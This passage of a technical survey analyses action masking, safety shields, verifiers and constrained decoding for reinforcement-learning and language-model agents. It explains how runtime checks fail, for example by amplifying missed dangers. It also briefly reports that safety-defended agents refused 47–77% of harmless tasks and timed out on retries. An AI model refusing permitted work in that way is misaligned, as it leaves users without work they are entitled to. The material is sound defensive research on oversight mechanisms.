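Here η is the learning rate, Adv(s,a) is the difference between the action's value and the policy's average, and E is the average over the states the agent visits. If the learning rate is 0.1, the overlap between features is 0.8, the action has probability 0.25 and its value is 1 below average, then κ is 0.02. Once K reaches 3, the robot opens the door with a probability of at most e⁻³/4, or about 0.012, so it would need about 80 attempts on average to open it once.

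The bound is exponential in K, but κ contains the action's own probability, so suppression slows down as the action becomes rarer. The formula therefore does not support Zabounidis and colleagues' description of the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. In the simplest case, where all states have the same features and the action's disadvantage stays constant, K grows like the logarithm of T and the probability falls roughly as 1/T. The action can still become very rare after millions of updates.

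Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which discourages the policy from ruling out any action. The analysis guarantees that with such a bonus the probability never falls below

exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) )

where r_max is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this floor is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is no protection at all. The real probability may be much higher, but a bonus large enough to guarantee that would also make the agent act more randomly everywhere else.

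#### How much suppression costs

The main tests used Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions in which the agent must use *descend* to reach deeper levels. Without a mask, the probability of *descend* on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained some masked agents to predict which actions were valid. This encourages the network to represent the difference between a staircase and a corridor, which masking alone does not do. The predictions can also replace the true mask at deployment. The training put more weight on errors that would change the agent's behaviour most. The table gives average returns on Craftax for three kinds of policy network.

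| Training | Test | Simple | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | no mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask | true mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask and predictor | true mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Mask and predictor | predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

Masking raised the final return by 13% with the simple network and by about 4% with the other two. In an older version of the game, the hybrid network did slightly worse with the mask. The agents without masks eventually relearned *descend*, so suppression mainly slowed their learning. Suppression would be more serious for an agent that has to learn from little data or never gets past the first door.

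Replacing true masks with predicted ones lowers the score of the agent trained with masks from 48.8 to 43.2, or about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% drop because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent trained without masks. Except with the simple network, the tests therefore give little reason to expect masked training to produce a better final policy when engineers have true masks in training but not at deployment. Agents trained with a mask but no predictor scored only −0.9 when they lost the true mask.

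### What the learner records after a correction

With a mask, the training record always contains the action the agent took. With a shield that replaces actions, the executed action can differ from the one the agent proposed. Suppose the robot proposes *forward* on square 2, the shield substitutes *wait*, and every step has a reward of −1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step. The table assumes a penalty of 1 for triggering the shield.

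| What the learner records | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | forward | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | forward | −2 |
| Executed action | wait | −1 |
| Both | forward, and separately wait | −2, and −1 |

The next state is square 2 in every case, because that is where the robot really is.

Recording *wait* accurately describes what happened, but PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions. If the policy almost never chooses *wait*, a batch full of *wait* records breaks this assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as deep Q-learning and SAC can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so they are better suited to these records.

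Recording *forward* keeps the data consistent with the policy. The robot in effect learns that going forward on square 2 leaves it standing still, which is true as long as the shield is there. But the data doesn't show that *forward* is dangerous, so the robot may keep proposing it if no other action yields more reward than waiting. The penalty discourages the robot from proposing it.

### Safeguarding the policy or the environment

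When a shield uses projection, the learning algorithm can treat the correction as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many of these algorithms have a critic, a second network that estimates how good states or actions are. If the shield is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the action the agent proposed. If it is part of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed action, and the algorithm also calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

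Markgraf and colleagues prove that the choice does not affect the best achievable return. For some algorithms, it does not affect training either. The two treatments produce exactly the same updates in A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, because it draws its actions at random and its critic values only states. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves it by following the slope of the critic's estimates.

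#### Action aliasing

Projection maps many proposals to the same permitted action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For the drone with two rotors whose total thrust must not exceed 10 newtons, projection turns the proposals (7, 5), (8, 6) and (9, 7) all into (6, 4). They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from the results to favor the proposal closest to the limit.

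Suppose the best action is (4, 4), which is well within the limit, and the value of any other action falls with its squared distance from that point. The policy currently proposes (8, 6), so the drone executes (6, 4). Projection cancels any small change in total thrust, so only changes in the difference between the rotors affect the result. Following the slope moves the proposal to (7, 7), which projection turns into (5, 5). The rotors are now equal, and the only remaining improvement is to reduce the total, but learning stops because the slope in that direction is zero.

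With a perfect critic, training would stop at this point under both treatments. If the shield is part of the policy, the gradient never has a component in the missing direction, because the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is zero in that direction. If the shield is part of the environment, the critic has to learn that its estimates should be flat in that direction. A real critic learns this imperfectly, and the remaining slope can help the policy move away from this point.

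Penalties reduce the problem. A common penalty is the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, so proposals further outside the limit get a lower value. If the shield is part of the environment, engineers subtract the penalty from the reward, so the critic's estimates also reflect corrections later in the run. If the shield is part of the policy, they usually add the distance directly to the quantity that training minimises. This term is zero at the limit, so it can bring proposals to the limit but not inside it, where the drone's best action lies. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that learns to predict future penalties. In their illustration, this brought the policy inside the limit.

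#### Which treatment works better

They tested both treatments on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's heating. With TD3 and no penalties, treating the shield as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where it was slightly worse. Several runs that treated the shield as part of the policy never converged.

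With the remedies, at least one version with the shield in the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the shield in the environment on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The main results use the best of four penalty sizes for each method, so engineers who cannot try several may do worse. On the pendulum, large penalties in the reward sometimes hurt performance badly. For most purposes, leaving the shield in the environment and adding a modest penalty looks like the better starting point.

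### The benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three methods experimentally. They ran five algorithms with ten random seeds each on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The algorithms were TD3, SAC, deep Q-learning and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete.

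All the constrained agents stayed safe throughout training, while the unconstrained ones still broke the safety limits after training. On the quadrotor task, replacing rejected actions with random permitted ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Replacement also intervened less often than projection.

The results also depended on how the learner recorded corrections. For both replacement and projection, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These agents did better than the average unconstrained agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, particularly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because a replacement can be far from anything the policy would have chosen, while a projected action is usually close.

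The low ranking of masking is weak evidence about masks in general. No method for masking continuous actions existed, so Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one that shrinks the whole range of actions to a permitted box with the same centre. When the permitted actions do not fill such a box, the mask excludes some of them. They found masking effective and easy to implement for discrete actions.

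Later results did not confirm the ranking. In the 2024 comparison by Stolz and colleagues, which used better continuous masks, random replacement did much worse than masking on obstacle avoidance and the two-legged walker, and came close only on the quadrotor tasks. Random replacement may be adequate for a system that only has to stay balanced, where many permitted actions are acceptable, but a walking robot needs a coordinated sequence of actions.

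The evidence for penalties is more consistent, but they can also reduce performance. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests with A2C, penalties greatly improved both balancing tasks and slightly reduced the return on obstacle avoidance. Safety and good performance go together in balancing, but the shortest route in obstacle avoidance runs close to the obstacles, and a penalty can push the agent away from it. Valid action suppression suggests another risk. If the delivery robot is penalized for proposing *forward* near the stairs, it may also become less likely to propose it in an empty corridor.

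### Masks built from human heuristics

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* uses masks to build in rules that human planners already follow. It trains PPO agents on three problems, each with and without the masks.

The first problem was the storage system with lanes, which reorders cars before painting so that the paint shop changes colour less often. With eight lanes of eight cars, an agent with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as an agent without any. With two lanes of two cars, there was almost no difference. The masks also sped up learning. On a medium-sized system, the agent without masks was penalised for every impossible move, and its rewards took 500,000 steps to become positive. When impossible moves were masked, rewards were positive from the first episode.

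In the next problem, the agent had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 units all day. It could switch off the air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time, and found out whether it had succeeded only at the end of the day. The mask allowed this action only when the forecast for the next period reached a threshold. The table shows the percentage of days on which the trained agent succeeded.

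| Forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 31 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 34 |

An agent that acts at random uses up its three chances early in the day and almost never sees a success. A strict mask saves those chances for the peaks. But a threshold of 1.2 is so close to the limit that the mask nearly solves the problem by itself, leaving the agent little to learn. The result is good evidence that a mask can make a hard exploration problem solvable if someone already knows roughly what the solution is.

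#### When the mask excludes the best policy

The third problem was deciding how much stock to order. Planners often follow a base-stock rule, ordering enough to bring stock on hand plus stock on order up to a fixed level. One mask restricted the agent to orders within 10 units of this amount, and another made it order at least this amount. Each unsold unit cost 1 per period. The table gives the average cost per period.

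| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

The base-stock rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale cost 4, both masks reduced costs by 2% to 5%. When it cost only 1, the rule ordered too much, and the masks prevented the agent from learning this. With random delivery times, the stricter minimum raised costs by 16%.

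Any policy that obeys a mask is also available without it, so a mask can never raise the best achievable return. It can only help the agent get closer to that return in the time available. If the mask excludes the best policy, more training will not recover the loss. Engineers accept this loss when the mask enforces safety, but that reason does not apply to a mask meant only to help the agent learn. They can test for the loss by training an agent without the mask, as this study did, or by loosening the mask once the agent has learned the basics.

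### Masks that change during training

*VAM* uses temporary masks to help language models learn chess. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer suggests the same move, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that position.

The prompt lists the moves the model may choose from. If none of the model's answers is the best move according to a chess engine, the software removes those answers from the list and asks again. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that keeps suggesting the same two would next see a list of 28. The software repeats this until the model finds the best move or the number of rounds reaches a limit. The procedure never removes the best move, so it avoids the problem with the stock-ordering masks.

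The software leaves the logits unchanged and gives the model a fixed penalty for picking a move outside the list, so the mask is a rule that the model has to learn to follow. This simplifies training because each answer is an ordinary sample from the model given the prompt, so the sampling and the update use the same policy with no need to store a mask. But the model can still break the rule, and the best policy would be certain to obey it only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

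Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each solved more of 10,000 chess puzzles after training with the shrinking list than after ordinary GRPO with the same number of answers. The smaller model trained with the list also solved more puzzles than the larger one trained without it. In full games against a chess engine, the models trained with the list made better moves on average.

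The ordinary GRPO models also had the legal moves in their prompts and the same engine scoring their choices. The improvement therefore comes from removing moves the model has already tried, so it is evidence about exploration. The study did not compare written masks with masks on the logits, so it does not show which enforces a rule better.

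## What happens when the check is wrong or no action passes

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the check never passes an unsafe action and that at least one action passes in every state. Engineers cannot always rely on either assumption. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 verifiers for robot policies and conclude that even a formal check gives a strong guarantee only if its criteria, its estimate of the robot's state and its model of the physics are accurate.

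### How renormalisation amplifies a missed danger

Suppose the check's map omits a glass cabinet beside the corridor. On this square the robot can also turn, which would take it into the cabinet. The base policy gives *forward* a probability of 0.90, and the check correctly rejects it because of the stairs. The check wrongly passes *turn*, which has a probability of 0.01. *Creep* and *wait* are safe, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03.

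| Action | Base policy | Renormalise | Failsafe (*wait*) | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward (caught) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| turn (missed) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| creep | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| wait | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The base policy puts 0.91 on unsafe actions, so every rule makes the robot much safer at this step. But renormalisation makes the unsafe action that the check missed ten times as likely, the full factor of 1/Z(s). The failsafe override leaves it at 0.01 because all the rejected probability goes to *wait*.

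The override's safety depends on its failsafe action. If engineers had chosen *turn*, the robot would hit the cabinet 91% of the time. Projection would have the same result if *turn* were the closest passing action to *forward*. Projection is especially vulnerable to errors in the check because it moves probability to the boundary of the permitted set, where a small error in the check's model is enough to pass an unsafe action.

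The override's advantage can also disappear over several steps. *Wait* leaves the robot on the same square, where the policy makes the same proposals again. The robot eventually leaves by creeping or turning, and under both renormalisation and the override it is six times as likely to creep as to turn. It therefore hits the cabinet one time in seven under either rule, though later under the override. A failsafe action reduces the total risk if it changes the situation, for example by backing the robot away from the stairs or alerting a member of staff.

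Weighting by safety amplifies the missed action in much the same way if the estimates wrongly rate *turn* as safe and correctly rate *forward* as almost certain to fail. Whole-run conditioning can amplify errors far more because it divides by the probability of a valid run. If only 6 runs in 100 million pass, an invalid run that wrongly passes can go from a base probability of one in a billion to about 1.7%.

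#### Weak policies and repeated draws

Let p be the probability that the base policy picks a safe action. Let T be the share of that probability that the check passes, and F the share of the unsafe probability that it passes. After renormalisation, the probability of a safe action is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives this formula as an upper bound on the share of correct answers among those a verifier accepts. For the robot, p is 0.09, T is 1 and F is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. The check removes almost 99% of the probability on unsafe actions, but one in ten of the actions it accepts is still unsafe.

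*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies the case where T is 1 and proves that the share of errors among accepted samples rises as the base model gets weaker. With the robot's check, 1.1% of accepted actions would be unsafe for a policy that is safe half the time, and 52% for one that is safe 1% of the time.

For the same reason, a long series of rejections is a warning that the action that finally passes may be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulated up to 200 attempts per task, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and a penalty of up to 8 for a wrong one that passed the check, such as code with a bug that its tests miss. The average reward soon stopped rising and could then fall, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a passing solution to one of the harder tasks that remained was more likely to be wrong. Engineers could therefore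 set a minimum for Z(s) and use the failsafe action whenever Z(s) is below it. With a minimum of 0.5, renormalisation can at most double the probability of a dangerous action that the check missed.

Running an unreliable check several times does not always help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct and 60% of the wrong ones pass the check three times in four. A majority vote over many checks accepts those wrong answers almost every time. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% with one check toward 50% as the number of checks grows.

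Choosing the best-looking action among those that pass can make the problem worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls the unsafe share left by a filter "contamination" and the further increase from then optimising for reward "amplification". Suppose the robot draws ten passing actions from the renormalised policy and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If turning looks like a shortcut, the robot turns whenever any of the ten draws is *turn*, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

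### What a wrong rejection costs

A check can also reject safe behaviour. Shihab and colleagues derive the exact effect on whole-run conditioning, measured as total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. For distributions μ and ν it is

TV(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)|

Let μ be the correct distribution over valid runs, and let ε be the total probability it gives to the runs that the check wrongly excludes. The sampler deletes those runs and divides the probabilities of the others by 1 − ε, which gives ν. The deleted runs contribute ε to the sum. Each remaining run gains μ(x) · ε/(1 − ε), and the remaining runs have a total probability of 1 − ε under μ, so together they contribute another ε. Half the sum is therefore

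TV(μ, ν) = ε

The error is exactly the share of valid probability that the check removed.

The same derivation works for a single renormalised choice. On square 5 the correct constrained policy gives *creep* 0.6, *wait* 0.3 and *open door* 0.1. If the check wrongly rejects *creep*, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the distance is ½(0.6 + 0.45 + 0.15) = 0.6. The distance depends on the total probability of the safe actions rejected, not their number, so rejecting a hundred that the policy rarely picks may have less effect than rejecting the most probable one. The result also means that no event, including finishing the task, can change in probability by more than ε.

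Small errors compound when the check is applied at each step. If it wrongly removes 5% of the correct policy's probability at every step, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the probability of correct runs remains after 20 steps. The distance over whole runs is then 0.64.

The formula requires that some valid runs survive. When Shihab and colleagues removed confirmed ownership of the order from the state in their refund task, the sampler could no longer distinguish customers who owned the order from those who did not. Its stored dead ends came to exclude every valid run. The sampler accepted 5 runs in 20,000 attempts, all while it was still building its list of dead ends. Three state descriptions that kept the necessary information excluded no valid runs, although the coarsest had only about a third as many classes as the finest.

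#### Interrupting runs that would have ended safely

When an agent retries failed steps, one wrong rejection can end the run. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a study of language-model agents with added safety defences. The defended agents failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model. When an agent refused a harmless step, the software retried it, triggered the same refusal and ran out of time. The timeout rate rose from 13% to as high as 99%.

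*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) offers a way to limit how often a filter interrupts runs that would have ended safely. Its filter tracks the probability that the base policy will finish safely and intervenes when this falls below a threshold c. With c = 0.1, on average fewer than one in ten of the interrupted runs would have ended safely without the intervention. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but a real filter has to estimate them.

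For agents that use software tools, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes the trade-off between needless interruptions and missed dangers as a curve. For each miss rate, the curve shows the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule based on a given score can reach. Once a rule is on the curve, only a more informative score can reduce both errors.

### When no action passes

Renormalisation is undefined when Z(s) is zero, either because no action passes or because the base policy gives the passing actions no probability.

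When the check rejects every action, software that masks logits with −10⁸ instead of −∞ can hide the problem. All the logits become equal, so softmax gives each rejected action the same probability, and the program picks one at random without raising an error.

When some actions pass but the policy gives them all zero probability, the agent can choose uniformly among them, as in the shield of Heck and colleagues. This assumes that all the passing actions are safe and that the differences between them don't matter much. If three actions pass and one is actually unsafe, the agent takes the unsafe one a third of the time.

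If no action passes the check, the agent needs a fallback. The formula in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy. It does not switch when some actions pass but the agent's policy gives them all zero probability, so a deterministic policy could still cause a division by zero. The default policy also has no safety guarantee unless someone has proved it safe.

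A failsafe action comes with a safety proof, which applies only from states where the failsafe still works. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train whose controller may always brake. Engineers can extract a failsafe controller automatically from some kinds of safety proof, but they often specify one by hand because that makes the run-time check faster. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that someone has provided one.

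Stopping needs no special controller if doing nothing is harmless. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that blocking a tool-using agent's action is always a safe default if the agent has not already broken the rule and the rule is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many actions. "Never delete a customer's file" is such a rule, but "Pay every approved refund eventually" is not, because blocking every payment forever violates it even though no finite record does. Physical systems also keep moving when an agent does nothing, so a robot that stops in front of a moving trolley may still be hit.

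Asking a person for help works only if someone is available, understands the situation and can respond in time. Wan and colleagues consider human judgements the closest to the task's intended goal, but also costly and sometimes inconsistent. A system must ask early enough to prevent a failure but seldom enough to keep the person's workload manageable. One method in their survey, *ThriftyDAgger*, asks for help when the current state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, and limits the number of requests. Asking can't help a robot that is already sliding on oil towards the stairs, and in other cases the agent still needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

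If every action carries some risk, the agent can take the least risky one, as it does under the relative limits described earlier, but that risk may still be too high.

### Planning for a set of possible probabilities

Many checks depend on transition probabilities estimated from data. Suppose the robot slid in 10 of 100 trials of *forward*. The best single estimate is 10%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. A shield that uses only the estimate may pass actions that are too risky.

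The robust shielding method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026 replaces each estimate with a set of possible probabilities and plans for the worst of them. It first computes a bound β(s) on the probability of a violation from each state. The bound is 1 in bad states and elsewhere satisfies

β(s) ≥ min over a of max over μ in 𝒫(s,a) of E_μ[β(s′)]

where 𝒫(s,a) contains every distribution over next states that fits the data. As in the method this one extends, the agent proposes action probabilities together with a risk budget for each possible next state, here at least β(s′). The shield allows the proposal if the expected next budget, in the worst case, does not exceed the current one.

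Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.15 and its only risk is a single *forward* move. A shield that uses the 10% estimate lets it go forward every time. If the true chance of sliding is 17%, the risk exceeds the budget. The robust shield uses 17.6%, so it allows *forward* with a probability of at most 0.85, which keeps the true risk below 0.15.

If the shield rejects a proposal, it can use a distribution stored when it computed β, so it always has an answer. The guarantee has four main requirements:

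- The safety-relevant part of the environment must have a finite model.
- Some policy must meet the limit even in the worst case.
- The sets must contain the true probabilities.
- Engineers must know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that a possible transition can have.

Data alone cannot replace the last requirement, because even after 100 trials without a slide, the same kind of interval still includes a 3.6% chance of one.

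Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man. They used up to 20,000 samples for each state and action and built the sets with 95% confidence. The required probability of staying safe ranged from 50% to 99%. The robust shields met the requirement whenever they could be built from the data. Shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often failed the requirement with small or moderate samples.

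Rewards were lower when data were scarce. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave sets so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would get through 15 episodes without a failure almost half the time. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the proof. The method also samples every state and action in advance, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real robot that could fall down a staircase.

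### Adapting the shield as data arrive

The adaptive shield that Brorholt and colleagues published in August 2026 avoids this need by learning the probabilities while the agent trains, but it assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible. At first, a cautious version of the shield mostly falls back on the actions closest to the safest one. In four of their five environments, one or two updates were usually enough for actions to pass the normal risk limit.

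Brorholt and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the probabilities. The intervals from Galesloot and colleagues' offline shield sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The adaptive shield's default method narrows its intervals faster, but with finite data it does not guarantee that they contain the true probabilities. The adaptive shield therefore provides some protection during learning, but without a firm guarantee.

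They ran each configuration 100 times. The results depended heavily on how many steps ahead the shield calculated risk. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its percentage of unsafe episodes in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two 100-step roads. "Gravity" is the gravity-well task described earlier.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads (reward / unsafe) | Gravity (reward / unsafe) |
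|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

A shield with a 75-step look-ahead still let the agent take the dangerous road. More data would not correct errors caused by the look-ahead.

Updating the shield more often did not always help either. When it was updated every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the final policy's rate of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.0% to 9.7% in a task where the agent has to get around a predator. In the gravity task, the rate fell from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward dropped from 12.9 to −2.3. Each update can also disrupt learning because it suddenly changes which actions the agent can choose.

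*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* requires an initial set of states where engineers already know how to keep the system safe with high probability. As data arrive, the method proposes a larger set, which the shield uses only after a separate step has certified it. The shield therefore has acceptable actions from the start, provided engineers know enough to supply the initial set.

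### Deciding when to act at all

Statistical methods can also decide whether a system should act or hold back. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) proposes such a method for language models that specialise in one field. Its main example is a hospital's model for clinical questions. A rule-based verifier flags answers with errors such as a wrong dosage, and a contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail. The method decides whether to release an answer using a confidence score and the verifier's verdicts on earlier answers, but not its verdict on the current one.

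The method considers 15 possible confidence thresholds and keeps a running score E for each, starting at 1. After every answer that a threshold would have released, it updates

E ← E · (1 − λ(f − α))

where f is 1 if the answer failed and 0 if it passed, α is the permitted failure rate and λ is the size of a bet that the threshold is safe. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies E by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the threshold's true failure rate is at least α, E does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of E *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe, however often someone looks at it.

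To keep the total chance of a false certification to 5%, the method initially requires a score of about 494. With these numbers, a threshold would need 128 passes in a row to reach that score. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified, and releases nothing if none has.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. The model can keep learning, but only between answers. The proof also assumes that failures become more common as confidence falls and that the safe threshold does not drift too quickly.

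They tested the method on eight sets of questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with six permitted failure rates and ten runs of each combination. The failure rate never exceeded the limit in the 480 runs. At the failure rates chosen for the main comparison, the method released 53% of its answers on average. A standard alternative, conformal risk control, also stayed within the limit, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations. In five further tests, the models continued to train between batches of questions. The method stayed within the limit in all 100 runs of these tests and released at least half of the answers.

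They then put the questions in orders chosen to be difficult. There were again no violations in 160 runs, but the system released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes the method as never refusing outright. It also shows that a system can meet a limit on failures by not acting. That may be acceptable for a clinical assistant if a doctor can answer instead.

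The guarantee covers only the errors the verifier detects. If the verifier misses a dangerous drug interaction, the method counts the answer as a pass, and a series of such answers could lead the method to release more of them. Khosravi and Huo did not test unreliable verifiers.

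## Whether the method works when the actions cannot be listed

A language model that books travel or issues refunds acts through tool calls, which are short texts that name a program and give its arguments, such as a route and a date. Software can calculate the probability of any one call by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token strings, and no program can go through them all to find the active set or add up Z(s).

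Engineers therefore use substitutes. They mask forbidden tokens while the model writes the call, or they check the finished call and, if it fails, either ask for another or only block it.

Suppose a company's agent books trips with calls that contain only a means of transport and a class, in that order. It picks *flight* with probability 0.6 and *train* with probability 0.4. It then picks first class for 90% of flights and 10% of trains, and standard class for the rest. Company policy allows only standard class, so Z is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. The table's feedback column assumes that after a first-class flight fails the check, the agent switches to a standard flight 80% of the time and to a standard train otherwise. It also assumes that after a first-class train fails, the agent always switches to a standard train.

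| Call | Base policy | Renormalised | Token mask | Retry with feedback | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight, standard | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| train, standard | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| flight, first | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train, first | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no booking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

Resampling draws fresh calls from the unchanged model until one passes. It needs no list of actions and gives exactly the probabilities in the renormalised column, here after 2.4 draws on average. Blocking keeps the same ratio of six trains to one flight among the calls that pass, but leaves the traveller without a booking 58% of the time. The token mask and the retry with feedback each produce a different policy.

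### Masking tokens as the model writes

Engineers can apply the constrained decoding described earlier to the text of a call. A program determines which tokens may come next. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls this program a completion engine.

In the travel example, the engine allows both *flight* and *train* because each can be followed by standard class. It restricts the policy only at the choice of class, so 60% of the bookings are flights. Step-by-step masking causes the same shift in complete strings.

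*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for company agents that depends on this distinction. It defines the permitted actions as those that satisfy every safety predicate, and the safe policy as the original policy renormalised over those actions. It notes that renormalising keeps the original order of preference among safe actions. However, the runtime enforces the safe policy by masking tokens, which reverses the order in the travel example. The odds are six to one for the train under the renormalised policy, but three to two for the flight under the masked one.

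As with complete strings, masking and renormalising agree if the surviving tokens at each step all have the same chance of leading to a permitted call. That would be true here if the model picked first class equally often for flights and trains. It is also true when only one call is permitted. For a rule that bans a whole tool, it depends on the tools' names. Suppose the model gives *book_flight* a probability of 0.6 and *book_train* and *check_distance* 0.2 each, and the policy bans flights. Renormalising gives the other two 0.5 each. But if the model writes *book_* as a separate token, it picks that token with probability 0.8 and the mask then allows only *train*, so *book_train* gets 0.8. The mask would match renormalising if the banned name differed from the others at its first token.

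Cao and colleagues say that the mask removes tokens "that would lead to unsafe action completions", which can be read in two ways. If the mask removes every token that *could* lead to an unsafe call, it removes both *flight* and *train* and leaves the agent with no options. If it removes only tokens that *must* lead to one, the engine has to check whether any permitted completion exists. The engine can use a grammar to check this for a data format, but the check is much harder for a rule such as "refund only customers with an open complaint", where the answer is in a database.

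They prefer masking because a filter on finished actions requires anticipating every possible violation. But the mask relies on the same predicates as the filter, so it also misses violations that nobody anticipated. The framework is a design proposal, and the paper includes no evaluation of it.

A mask that enforces only the format of a tool call can still allow calls that violate policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in customer-service benchmarks carry out any well-formed call, including one that cancels a non-refundable reservation. A format mask can also prevent the model from declining to call a tool when that is the right response. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes declining as half of a tool-calling model's job, so the grammar needs an option for it.

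### Redrawing and retrying

Redraws follow the renormalised policy only if each starts from the same context and sampling is random. A model that always takes the most probable token will generate the same rejected call every time.

Many agents write out their reasoning before the call, so engineers also have to decide how much to redraw. Suppose the travel agent settles on a flight or a train in its reasoning. If the software redraws the reasoning and the call together, 14% of bookings are flights. If it keeps the reasoning and redraws only the call, 60% are flights. The first method renormalises the policy over complete responses, and the second renormalises it over calls given the reasoning. Auton's agents choose their actions given a reasoning trace, but its formula for the safe policy omits the trace, so it is unclear which of the two policies is meant.

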